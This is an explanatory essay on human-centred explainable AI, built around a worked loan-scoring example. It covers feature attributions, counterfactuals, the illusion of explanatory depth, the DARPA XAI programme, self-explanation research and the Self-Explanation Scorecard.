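# Psychological principles for human-centred explainable AI, and why machine-learning work often neglects them

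## What explainable AI is, and what psychologists mean by explanation and comprehension

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. The aim is older than modern machine learning. MYCIN, a research system of the early 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could list the hand-written rules that had led to a diagnosis, in a form doctors could read. Most AI systems today have no such rules. They learn from data and store what they learn as a great many numbers, which even the people who trained the system cannot read as reasons. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce an explanation after the fact. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) calls the person who receives the explanation the explainee. This person may be a loan applicant, a doctor checking a diagnosis or an engineer looking for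 a bug.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded a large explainable AI (XAI) programme in the late 2010s. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the literature for that programme, focusing on the question "What makes for a good explanation?" Computer scientists and psychologists have tended to approach this question in opposite ways.

### One refusal, several explanations

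Take a lender that scores each applicant with a formula, with money in thousands:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one missed payment scores 60 − 36 − 10 = 14, so the lender refuses the application. Real scoring models are usually more complicated, but readers can check every explanation of this one by hand.

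A feature attribution is a common kind of explanation that gives each input a number for its share in the output. Working out the shares requires something to compare the score of 14 with, usually a typical case. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 35, a debt of 10 and a number of missed payments that rounds to zero. That applicant scores 70 − 30 − 0 = 40, so the shares must account for the 26-point difference between the two scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used attribution method. For a linear formula like the lender's, if the inputs vary independently, each input's share is its weight times its distance from the average.

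| Input | Applicant | Average | Difference | Weight | Share in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | −5 | 2 | −10 |
| Debt | 12 | 10 | +2 | −3 | −6 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | +1 | −10 | −10 |

The shares sum to −26, and 40 − 26 gives back the 14. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

Dividing a score among inputs is harder when the inputs interact. Suppose the lender took off the 10 points for a missed payment only when the debt was also above 11. If we start from the average applicant and swap in the real values one at a time, the penalty applies only once both values are in, so it is attributed to whichever was added second. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which assigns half the penalty to each of the two inputs. Lloyd Shapley proposed this averaging rule in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players. Lundberg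 and Lee showed that it gives the only additive attribution that has local accuracy, assigns a missing input a share of zero, and never assigns an input a smaller share when its contribution grows.

The applicant learns from the attribution that income and the missed payment counted equally against them, and that debt counted for less. They do not learn what score they need for approval or how to reach it. They may also wrongly conclude that debt is the least worth working on because its share is the smallest. Cutting debt by a thousand adds 3 points to the score, while raising income by a thousand adds only 2.

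The shares also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. If the comparison is with someone who has an income of 30, a debt of 5 and no missed payments, and who scores 45, income has a share of 0, debt −21 and the missed payment −10. Income drops out of the explanation even though the applicant and the formula are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices of this kind, which users rarely see. Methods differ in these choices, so their results differ too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means an identical ordering of the inputs and 0 means no relation.

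A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what change in the input would have changed the output. The applicant is 6 points short, and any of three single changes would have been enough:

- a debt of 10 instead of 12 (score 20)
- an income of 33 instead of 30 (score 20)
- no missed payment (score 24)

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss using such statements to understand a decision, contest it, and alter future ones. In the loan case, the applicant can see how near they came to approval and has a target of paying off 2,000 of debt. If the missed payment was a clerical error, they can contest the decision, knowing that correcting the error would have been enough by itself.

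The counterfactuals, in turn, leave out most of the formula. An applicant who hears only that a debt of 10 would have brought approval can't tell that the missed payment took 10 points off their score. Endless other combinations also reach 20, such as an income of 31.5 with a debt of 11, so somebody has to choose which ones to show. Of the three shown here, the one about the missed payment is useless as advice, since nobody can go back and make a payment on time. Each counterfactual also assumes that nothing else changes, which is false if the applicant clears the debt by skipping a bill. Neither the attribution nor the counterfactuals explain the weights themselves, such as why the lender treats one missed payment as equal to 5,000 in income.

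### Local explanations, global explanations and heat maps

The attribution and the counterfactuals are both local explanations because they concern one output. A global explanation describes how the system works in general. For this lender, the formula and the threshold are a complete global explanation, and anybody who has them can derive everything above. As Lundberg and Lee put it, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." But the applicant would still have to do the derivation, and probably cares more about their own case than about the formula.

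A large neural network is too complex to serve as its own explanation. Local methods instead describe how the model behaves for inputs close to a particular one. LIME, an earlier method that Lundberg and Lee incorporate into their own scheme, generates variations on one input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to these outputs, giving most weight to the variations closest to the original. The formula can be accurate for applicants much like this one but inaccurate for everyone else, so a reader who mistakes it for a global explanation will be misled with no sign of the error.

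For an image, a list of each pixel's contribution would have several hundred thousand entries, which is too long to be useful. A saliency map shows these contributions as a heat map over the picture, with the brightest colours on the parts that mattered most. Some methods compute how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. LIME divides the picture into patches, replaces some of them with the average of the neighbouring pixels, and estimates each patch's contribution from many such trials.

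Heat maps are good at showing when an image recogniser relies on something irrelevant. One recogniser, reported in 2017, had learned to identify photographs of horses by a copyright tag on them. A heat map for such a system highlights the tag, and even an untrained viewer can see that something is wrong. The viewer learns much less when the map highlights the horse, because the map only marks a region. The system might be responding to the horse's outline, its colour, the texture of its coat or the saddle, and people supply that detail themselves.

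### What it takes to understand a system

Psychologists begin with that filling-in. Much of their research on explanation, as Mueller and colleagues note, concerns mental models. A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works, which they use to predict what it will do. It can be wrong and still seem adequate. For example, many people turn a thermostat well past the temperature they want because they picture it as a tap that lets in heat faster the further it is opened. The loan applicant who concludes from the attribution that debt hardly matters has also formed a faulty mental model, even though the attribution's numbers are correct.

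Nobody can inspect a mental model directly, so researchers infer it from what people say and do. Mueller and colleagues favour having people predict what an AI system will decide and then interviewing them about how they arrived at the prediction. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, goes further and argues that understanding is an ability, which a person shows by answering questions about what would happen if things were different. On this view, an inner model probably helps to produce the ability, but understanding is judged by performance, and we judge the model correct because the answers are correct. In the loan example, we could ask an applicant whether the lender would have approved an income of 32 with nothing else changed. It would not have, because the score would be 18. An applicant who can answer a range of such questions understands the decision,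 whatever mental model they have, if any.

Reading researchers arrived at a similar distinction. The psychologist Walter Kintsch, working at first with the linguist Teun van Dijk in the early 1980s, separated three things a reader may take away from a text. The first is the exact wording, which most people forget quickly. The second is the textbase, the network of statements the text contains. The third is the situation model, a representation of the state of affairs the text describes, which readers construct by combining the text with what they already know. In Kintsch's later account, this construction has two steps. The words first call up loosely associated ideas, many of them irrelevant. Ideas that fit together then strengthen one another, and the rest fade. Readers with little background knowledge have few ideas to call up, so they may finish with a decent textbase and almost no situation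 model.

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "Your debt lowered your score by 6 points compared with the average applicant." A reader who can repeat the sentence a week later, or paraphrase it, would pass a memory test without showing that they understand what a smaller debt would have done. For that they need to know that the score is a sum, that approval depends on a threshold, and that the 6-point reduction shrinks as the debt approaches the average. The sentence includes none of this, so comprehension in Kintsch's sense depends on the reader supplying it or on somebody else having supplied it earlier.

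Psychologists use the term self-explanation for making sense of material by explaining it to oneself, and they have studied it mainly as a way of learning. XAI researchers often rely on it without acknowledging it. Mueller and colleagues point out that experiments on AI explanations tacitly leave participants to do this work. An applicant who receives three negative numbers in the post has to do the same.

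Miller focuses on everyday explanations, meaning explanations of why a particular event happened, and reports that people seek them to learn why one thing happened rather than another. The alternative that did not happen is called the foil, and an explanation that answers such a question is contrastive. The applicant presumably wants to know why the lender refused rather than approved, so approval is the foil and there are 6 points to explain. The attribution instead accounted for the 26 points between the applicant and an average applicant, which answers a different question.

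### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often cannot tell reliably whether they have understood something, so an XAI designer cannot depend on asking them. The best-known evidence for this comes from experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) and *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) both describe the procedure closely because they report experiments based on it.

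Participants first learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge of a device. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work and rated their understanding again. Next, they answered a diagnostic question that only somebody who knew the mechanism could answer, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short expert explanation and rated how much they had known at the start.

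Ratings fell once people had tried to explain, and Ylikoski relates that participants were often shocked at how little they knew. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later calculation, based on two of the original studies, that found an effect size of 0.49, or about half a standard deviation, which is medium by the usual conventions in psychology. Rozenblit and Keil also ran the test on other kinds of knowledge. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, the drop was much smaller for film plots and for facts such as capital cities, and there was no drop for procedures. People seem to know fairly well whether they can carry out a procedure such as cooking pasta, but they overrate their grasp of mechanisms. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

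Ylikoski sets out several reasons Keil gave for why people overestimate their understanding. When a device is in front of them, people mistake what they can see in it for what they know. They confuse knowing what a part is for with knowing how it works. They seldom have a clear idea of what a full explanation would look like, so they have nothing to check their understanding against. They also rarely explain mechanisms to anyone, so they have few past failures to learn from. All four reasons plausibly apply to someone looking at a neat chart of three bars.

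Silk-Eglit and Kurtz later suspected that part of the illusion came from the wording of the first question. People asked how well they understand a zipper may think of what it does and how to use it, and only afterwards discover that the experimenters meant the mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, a 2024 paper, illustrates this ambiguity with someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker, and who does not want to hear about radio waves. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate their understanding of 15 devices and explain two of them. Some students first gave a general rating, as in the original study, while others rated their knowledge of the physical workings specifically. The illusion was considerably smaller with the more specific question. It disappeared for a hand-operated air pump and shrank for the zipper.

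A different challenge comes from *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023). In three preregistered studies, people who had tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After struggling to explain a zipper, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. Trying to explain something may therefore work partly by making people humbler in general, whereas the standard reading is that it exposes gaps in what they know about that thing.

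Neither result makes the first rating a valid measure of understanding. If people judge how well they understand a mechanism by how familiar the device is, a designer who asks users "Do you understand how this system works?" will get the same inflated answers, whatever their cause. Expertise does not always prevent this. Gaviria and Corredor cite work by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, though not everyday ones. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that the illusion may grow when people get a shallow explanation from a source they consider authoritative, including an AI system. This is still a conjecture, but an explanation as shallow as a number with a minus sign could plausibly have that effect.

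### The question at issue

XAI can use findings like these as principles or as guidelines. A principle is a general statement about how explanation works, for instance that people overrate their grasp of mechanisms. A guideline is an instruction to a designer, for instance to check users' understanding by having them predict the system's next decision instead of asking whether the explanation was clear. Miller argues that the field should build on what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists already know about explanation, and complains that most XAI researchers have relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. Others would start by making explanations accurate about the model, or by running trials with the people who will use the system. The dispute is over whether guidelines for XAI should start with the psychology of explanation and comprehension, and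 how much designers lose if they start elsewhere.

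## The case for starting from psychology

The best-known image in the argument for psychology in XAI comes from Alan Cooper's *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blames frustrating high-tech products on programmers, who make the design decisions and end up designing for themselves. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argue that XAI risks the same problem. In their view, the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it will help anyone else, yet they are usually the ones who judge. They support this argument with a small count of how many XAI papers drew on research into human explanation.

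### The argument and its premises

Miller followed this with a survey of more than 250 social-science publications. It opens with the claim that anyone building machines that explain decisions to people can usefully start with how people explain things to each other. Miller adds that XAI is fundamentally a problem of interaction between people and machines, so the solution is not just "more AI".

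In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) criticise the typical project for starting with an assertion, such as that explanations should be simple, and ending with an algorithm that implements it. The developers don't show that the assertion is right or that the algorithm helps anyone. Testing with users would expose this, but it often comes too late to change the design. Software designers addressed the same problem by writing guidelines, such as Apple's for its interfaces, which summarise research on users before there is anything to test. Hoffman, Miller and colleagues (2023) offer XAI developers twelve principles for a similar purpose in *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users*. These works share many authors, so they represent one school of thought more than several independent judgements.

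Their shared argument has roughly this shape:

1. An explanation succeeds only if somebody understands the system better because of it.
2. Psychologists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have studied for decades how people explain and understand things.
3. The intuitions of people who build AI systems are a poor substitute for that research.
4. Findings about people explaining things to each other also hold, near enough, when a machine does the explaining.

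Conclusion: guidelines for XAI should start from the research.

An explanation has to produce understanding, but much of the research is about which explanations people like. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg cite experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred simple explanations even when more complicated ones were more likely to be true. They suggest that simple explanations may therefore be more useful when the main goal is trust. But a loan applicant could find a simple explanation satisfying and still misunderstand the lender's formula.

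The research is also less settled than "decades of study" may suggest. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg warn XAI researchers against two famous theories that some still use. One, from 1948, treats an explanation as a logical deduction from general laws. In the other, from 1967, people attribute an event to whatever tends to be present when it happens and absent when it does not. Later researchers found serious faults in both. A builder who consults psychology without expert help could easily adopt a theory that psychologists have dropped, which is one reason to work with psychologists directly.

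Miller defends the step from human explainers to machines the least. His main support is an argument by de Graaf and Malle that people attribute human traits to artificial agents, and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. This argument is more plausible for a household robot than for a credit-scoring formula.

The conclusion is weaker than the asylum image implies. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg praise the team behind LIME, who cited none of the relevant psychology but ran a series of experiments to find out how people judge their explanations. They recommend psychology as a starting point because many researchers cannot run such experiments, and they do not ask for human experiments in every paper. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues likewise concede that their principles do not guarantee success, and that any strong claim about a system needs tests with its intended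 users doing real work. Researchers in this school propose using psychology for the decisions that designers make before they have anything to test, not as a replacement for testing.

### Do people use explanations as the builders expect?

The claim about builders' intuitions is the easiest to check, because researchers can give people an explanation tool and see whether they use it as its makers intended. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) did this with data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability*. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their everyday work, such as missing values filled in badly. They then built six such problems into an exercise using 1994 US census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year.

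Eleven data scientists at a large technology company tried the exercise. Five used SHAP to explain a model too complex to read directly. The other six used a generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up one curve for each input. The lender's formula is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. A GAM needs no separate explanation method because anyone can plot the curves. All eleven received a short tutorial on their tool.

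On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, but only one spotted that three differently worded job categories all meant federal employees. For a tenth of the high earners, the researchers had replaced their ages with the average, 38, which made the model's predictions spike at that age. Four participants caught this. Another looked at the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The group rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

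Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These respondents were less confident in the model than those who saw the real charts, but they rated it just as ready for deployment. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis represented on a local explanation, and 1.9% on a global one. Around half did not understand the charts at all, and many of them mistook the scores for the model's predictions.

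This is strong evidence against trusting builders' intuitions, because the participants were so much like the builders. Cooper's programmers at least made things that other programmers could use. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their study used only one table of data, and that following people for longer might reveal different behaviour.

It gives less support to psychology as the remedy. People read the GAM charts more accurately and with less effort than the SHAP charts, but both tools came out of machine-learning research, and no group saw an explanation designed on psychological principles. The results show that designers need to check how people read their charts, but not that psychology would have produced better ones. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) comes closer to testing that. Ten machine-learning practitioners tried a tool modelled on human explanation.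 Most could answer questions with it, though they struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome was to begin with. We cannot tell from interviews with ten people whether the tool is better than SHAP.

Mueller, Veinott and colleagues cite the 2020 study as a sign that users' need for self-explanation is "paramount". But the explanations participants gave themselves were part of the problem. One respondent who saw the scrambled charts put together a story about a married, college-educated employee in the private sector and concluded that it made "actual sense". Encouraging self-explanation will not help much if nothing in the tool helps users catch bad explanations.

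Later work has mostly confirmed that explanation tools can mislead practitioners. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) report a preregistered experiment in which 119 practitioners answered questions about a model. People given ready-made GAM or SHAP charts spent a fifth as long on the questions as a control group without them, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Some of the time difference arose because the control group had to find or write code for any charts they wanted. This less easily explains the loss of accuracy, which the researchers attribute to people settling for an answer that seems good enough.

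Two other groups in that experiment had interactive tools that let them change inputs and compare cases. These tools did not help either, and they took more effort to use. This is some evidence against Hoffman and colleagues' claim that explanations work better when people can interact with them.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found that the easier an explanation was to understand, the more likely people were to read too much into it, even though it was truthful. They tested four kinds of explanation on 200 people, asking about both information the explanations contained and information they did not.

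The evidence on expertise is mixed. More experienced respondents in the 2020 survey read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) also reports that more experienced participants read SHAP better. But Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP and saw both groups make mistakes. Novices treated its output as the truth, while experts often dismissed it, and several experts blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model. The novices scored 80.9% on questions about the model and the experts 74.2%, but with so few people the gap could easily be due to chance.

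Distrust also appears outside the laboratory. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) draws on 42 interviews, in which only one practitioner reported using explainability techniques in a live product to make it more trustworthy. Several others said the explanations did not always make sense. Builders who expect measured, informed use of their tools may find that people trust them blindly or not at all.

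### Lessons from expert systems and tutors

Proponents also argue that earlier builders tried to explain AI systems without much attention to the user, and that these attempts went badly. Mueller and colleagues recount this history at length in their 2019 review. William Clancey, who co-wrote the review, had built several of the systems it covers.

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Like most expert systems of its time, it produced explanations by restating its rules. William Swartout's XPLAIN, which advised on a heart drug, might prompt a doctor for the patient's calcium level. If the doctor asked why, the program's output was that its goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This accurately described what the program was doing but didn't explain why calcium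 matters.

MYCIN had the same gap. One of its rules was that an infection in a patient living in California's San Joaquin Valley might be fungal. The program could display this rule but not justify it, because its builders had never entered the reason. Swartout and Johanna Moore later criticized what they called the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that replaying a program's steps explains them.

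Doctors did want explanations. In a ranking of 15 abilities they might want from a diagnostic program, explaining its decisions came first and never making a wrong diagnosis came 14th. But MYCIN's failure to reach the clinic had practical causes besides poor explanations. Hospitals had no patient databases for it to draw on and no computer terminals on the wards, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

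Second-generation systems tried to supply what was missing. Clancey's NEOMYCIN spelled out the diagnostic strategy that MYCIN's rules had left implicit. Swartout later worked on systems that kept the medical knowledge behind each rule, so that the program could justify the rule as well as state it. Moore and Swartout argued that explanation should be a dialogue in which users can ask follow-up questions and the program takes account of what it has already told them.

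Clancey also turned MYCIN's rules into GUIDON, a tutor for medical students. GUIDON tracked which patient data a student asked for and which diagnoses they proposed, then worked backwards through the rules to infer what the student had failed to consider, so it could fit its teaching to their reasoning. The most impressive result came from SHERLOCK, which taught fault-finding in electronic circuits. After about 25 hours of training on it, apprentices with three years' experience outperformed technicians with ten years or more.

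SHERLOCK shows how much a program can achieve when it adapts to the learner, but it taught electronics rather than explaining its own decisions. The researcher who tested it attributed the gains to realistic practice problems. SHERLOCK could also draw on established expert knowledge of its subject, and no such knowledge exists for the inside of a neural network.

Research on explanation then slowed for about two decades, along with interest in expert systems. When it revived in the 2010s, Mueller and colleagues argue, it returned to the first generation's approach of trying to expose a system's inner workings. The comparison fits a list of SHAP values, which recaps a calculation much as MYCIN recapped its rules. The newer systems are also harder to explain this way because they contain no expert's rules to translate.

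The history is better evidence for studying users than for starting from psychological theory. Miller points out that the work on expert systems came before much of the social science research on explanation. The people who built expert systems learned by seeing them disappoint users. Some of their ideas anticipated the later principles. For example, MYCIN could already answer contrastive questions of the form "Why didn't you conclude Y?" Proponents can fairly say that these lessons took a decade of work to learn, and that later builders could have read about them.

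### The DARPA programme and its two models

DARPA called for proposals for its XAI programme in 2016, and the programme ran from 2018 to 2021, according to Hoffman and colleagues. It concentrated on machine learning, especially deep neural networks. DARPA also funded psychologists, whose work under the programme includes the 2019 review and the 2021 principles.

The programme's original model of explanation runs in one direction. The system generates an explanation, the user receives it, and good effects follow. Evaluators take measurements at four points:

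- whether the explanation meets general standards, such as being succinct
- whether users find it satisfying
- whether they understand it
- whether they perform better because of it

Measuring satisfaction separately from understanding was a sensible precaution because people readily overrate how well they understand mechanisms. But the model was also based on the assumption that users would learn how the system works at the start, receive explanations of particular decisions later, and come to trust the system if the explanations were good.

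Hoffman and colleagues use the term "spoon feeding" for the idea that people simply take in an explanation. They argue that people work to make sense of the system using whatever material they have, and that explanations are one of several sources. In their revised model, the user forms a mental model, acts on it, sees what happens and refines it. This loop includes the joint performance of the person and the machine. Trust keeps rising and falling, and can collapse when the system makes a mistake that no human would make.

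Suppose a loan officer makes the applicant's mistake and concludes from the attribution that debt hardly matters. An evaluator following the original model might give the officer a questionnaire at this point and record that the officer is satisfied. The next applicant has the same income and missed payment but a debt of 10 instead of 12, and the lender approves the loan with a score of exactly 20. The officer is surprised, looks again, and realises that a small change in debt can matter a great deal near the threshold. On the revised model, much of the understanding comes from this second look, so designers should make such comparisons easy to find and evaluators should keep measuring long enough to capture them.

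Hoffman and colleagues base the revision partly on research into learning and partly on a large collection of cases in which one person explained a complex system to another. General accounts of how a system works often included particular examples, and accounts of particular events often included generalisations, so the explanations did not follow the sequence in the original model. This is good evidence about human conversations, but it does not show that people who use an AI system for longer form a more accurate mental model of it. The loan officer could just as well have explained the surprise away.

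The accuracy of the officer's revised mental model depends first on whether the explanations are faithful to the system, which psychology cannot ensure. It is also unclear whether findings about human explainers apply to machines, and whether general principles are useful to a designer who could instead run a trial with the loan officers. Even a correct mental model may not improve the decisions people make with it, and if performance is part of the test, the psychologists' case requires better decisions too.

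## Principles about how people build understanding

Psychologists in the DARPA programme condensed the research into two lists of principles for people who build explainable systems. Mueller and colleagues published fourteen in 2021, and Hoffman and colleagues published twelve in 2023. Four researchers worked on both lists, which largely overlap. The table matches the principles by subject and shortens their wording.

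| Subject | 2021 list | 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | Support active self-explanation | All explanation involves self-explanation |
| Changing beliefs | Explaining transforms what people know | (part of the principle above) |
| Exploration over time | Explaining is a process, not a property of a text or picture; build explanatory systems, not single explanations; combine methods; explanation is never a one-off | Explanation is exploration; it is interaction and never a one-off |
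| Triggers | Something triggers the need for an explanation | People need explanations most when there is a trigger |
| Trust | Transparency is not enough, and trust keeps changing | Trust is a process, not a state |
| Engagement | (none) | People do not necessarily engage with explanations |
| Content | Use differences and contrasts | Use differences and contrasts |
| Users and their work | Work matters; context matters | Explanation depends on the user's needs; it depends on the goals of the work |
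| Evaluation | Explanations have many different effects; measurement matters; understanding is central | Test on realistic tasks; test with representative users; find out what users are thinking |

Some entries are principles in the strict sense, such as the claim that surprise triggers the need for an explanation, while others are already guidelines, such as the advice to build explanatory systems. The first six rows concern how people come to understand a system. Of these, self-explanation is the one psychologists have tested most thoroughly as a way of learning.

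### Explaining things to oneself

People still have to connect an explanation with what they already know, however clear it is. Hoffman and colleagues list this principle first and state it as a golden rule: "Explain unto others in such a way as to help them explain to themselves."

The best-known evidence comes from *Self-Explanations*, a 1989 study in which Chi, Bassok and colleagues examined why some physics students learn more than others from the same worked example. Textbook examples leave a lot out. In one used in the study, a weight hangs from three strings that meet in a knot, and the solution treats the knot as "the body" without explanation. This works because the knot is at rest, so the forces on it must cancel, which gives the equations. A student who doesn't work that out can copy the steps but won't know when to use them again.

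Eight students who had not taken college physics worked through textbook chapters until they could answer questions on them. They then talked aloud while studying three worked examples, and solved 19 problems. The study took each student 8 to 29 hours. The researchers split the students by score into a top four, who averaged 82% on the problems, and a bottom four, who averaged 46%.

The top four students had offered 15.9 explanations of the physics per example, and the bottom four 4.3. (The counts in the journal version are 15.3 and 2.8.) Nearly all the stronger students' explanations gave a reason, a consequence or a purpose for a step, while about a third of the weaker students' only described the diagram. Both groups had stated Newton's laws equally well beforehand, so the stronger students did not simply start with a better grasp of the laws.

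This is still a correlation among eight people. Good students may both explain more and solve more, without the explaining helping them. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) reports an experiment that tested this. Fourteen eighth-graders explained each of the 101 sentences in a text about blood circulation, while ten others read the text twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the pupils who explained and by 22 among those who reread. On the harder questions, such as why a hole in the wall between the heart's two sides would make oxygen delivery less efficient, the gains were 22.6 and 12.5 points. But the pupils who explained also spent more time on the text, a little over two hours against a little over one.

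Many similar experiments followed. *Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) pools the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis of 69 comparisons and 5,917 people. Prompting people to self-explain improved their results by 0.55 standard deviations on average. This means that about 70% of the learners with prompts did better than the average learner without them, according to *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a research summary for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht.

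The average conceals differences that matter to an XAI designer:

| Comparison | Advantage of self-explanation | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Against no additional explanation | 0.67 | 41 |
| Against a ready-made explanation | 0.35 | 6 |
| Against another study technique | 0.30 | 7 |
| Where both groups took equally long | 0.41 | 5 |
| Where self-explainers took longer | 0.72 | 16 |

The second row best matches the choice designers usually face, between giving people an explanation and helping them produce one. The advantage of 0.35 for self-explanation suggests that producing an explanation helps in itself. If self-explanation worked only by filling gaps in the material, a ready-made explanation that filled the same gaps should work just as well. However, there are only six comparisons, and individual experiments disagree.

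Time probably accounts for part of the benefit, but most studies did not report how long each group took. Bisra describes one experiment in which researchers gave a comparison group extra mathematics problems to fill the same time, and the two groups learned about equally well.

The wording of a prompt may matter too. Requests to elaborate on a concept had an average effect of 0.87, whereas requests to reflect on one's own planning or performance had an effect of 0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Prompts of all kinds, including hints and feedback, seem to help somewhat less. *Effective Scaffolding Through Prompts in Digital Learning*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, gives an average effect of 0.39 across 68 experiments, before correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

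These experiments support the guideline that people should do some of the explaining themselves. A loan officer's screen could prompt the officer to explain why the lender refused an applicant before it shows the calculation. Bisra cites a study by Cho and Jonassen in which students did best when they compared their own explanation with one supplied to them. The officer could make the same comparison once the calculation appears.

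The comparison matters because people's own explanations are often wrong. In the 1994 study, the four pupils who explained most averaged 87 self-explanations each, of which 61 were correct. Four others averaged 29, of which 14 were correct. All these pupils were working from a good textbook, so they could correct a bad guess as they read on. A loan applicant given only three negative numbers has nothing to check a guess against. The data scientists who made sense of scrambled charts were in much the same position.

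### The Self-Explanation Scorecard

Designers can help people explain a system to themselves by giving them good material to work with. Klein, Hoffman and Mueller (2021) offer a way to assess what a system provides in *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems*. Mueller and colleagues describe the scorecard's eight levels, which range from no explanation to a diagnosis of the system's failures.

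To apply the upper levels to the loan system, we need a case that went wrong. Suppose a second person with an income of 45, a debt of 20 and no missed payments scored 90 − 60 = 30, and the lender approved the loan, but the person then stopped repaying.

| Level | What the user receives | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Null | No explanation | "Refused" |
| 2. Features | The inputs or regions that mattered | Income −10, debt −6, missed payment −10 |
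| 3. Successes | Examples of the system working | A past applicant whom the lender approved and who repaid |
| 4. Mechanisms | A general description of how the system works | "We add points for income, take points off for debt and missed payments, and approve high scores" |
| 5. AI reasoning | The steps or rules behind a decision | 60 − 36 − 10 = 14, which is below 20 |
| 6. Failures | Examples of mistakes | The second borrower, who scored 30 and stopped repaying |
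| 7. Comparisons | Similar cases with different results, or counterfactuals | The same applicant with a debt of 10, who scores 20 and gets the loan |
| 8. Diagnoses of failures | Reasons for the mistakes | The formula ignores job security, and the second borrower's contract was about to end |

The table shows how little a bare feature attribution offers. Mueller and colleagues consider surface features of limited use alone but more useful alongside examples of successes and failures. They rate failures highly because failures show where a system's competence ends. The officer who knows about the second borrower has a reason to ask the next applicant about their contract, and no attribution would have suggested that question.

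Mueller and colleagues order the levels by the complexity of the reasoning they support. They suppose only that higher levels generally give more relevant information, not that they always work better. For example, an applicant refused by the loan system has little use for the story of someone else's default (level 6) and would probably gain more from the calculation (level 5). Because the formula is so simple, anyone who has the calculation, the weights and the threshold can also work out the comparison at level 7. With a large neural network, however, a display of the reasoning may be unreadable, and examples of the network's mistakes could be far more useful.

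The Scorecard also ranks kinds of material without measuring their quality. A lender could reach level 8 even if its diagnosis were wrong or nobody read it. The Scorecard works best for helping developers notice during design what they have left out, which is how Mueller and colleagues say they have used it.

### Exploration over more than one session

Both lists hold that whether a sentence or a chart is an explanation depends on who reads it. Hoffman and colleagues prefer to describe explanation as exploration, an idea they connect with the philosopher John Dewey's theory of inquiry. They warn that an explanation can impair learning if it doesn't encourage people to discover patterns. They think people need a way to try out cases for themselves.

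For the applicant, this might be a form where they can change their income, debt and missed payments and see the new score. By changing one input at a time, they could work out every weight in the formula with four queries, one for their real details and one for each input. They would then know far more than the attribution or a single counterfactual would tell them, which might lead a lender to object to the form.

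AI systems change, which is one reason for the advice that explanation is never a one-off. Suppose the applicant learns that a debt of 10,000 would have been low enough, pays off 2,000 and applies again. In the meantime the lender has updated its formula with new data, and each thousand of debt now lowers the score by 4 points instead of 3. The applicant scores 60 − 40 − 10 = 10, which is lower than the first time. The original explanation was correct when the lender gave it, but the applicant needed to hear about the change. Hoffman and colleagues add, however, that once somebody has learned an explanation, the system need not repeat it unless something important has changed.

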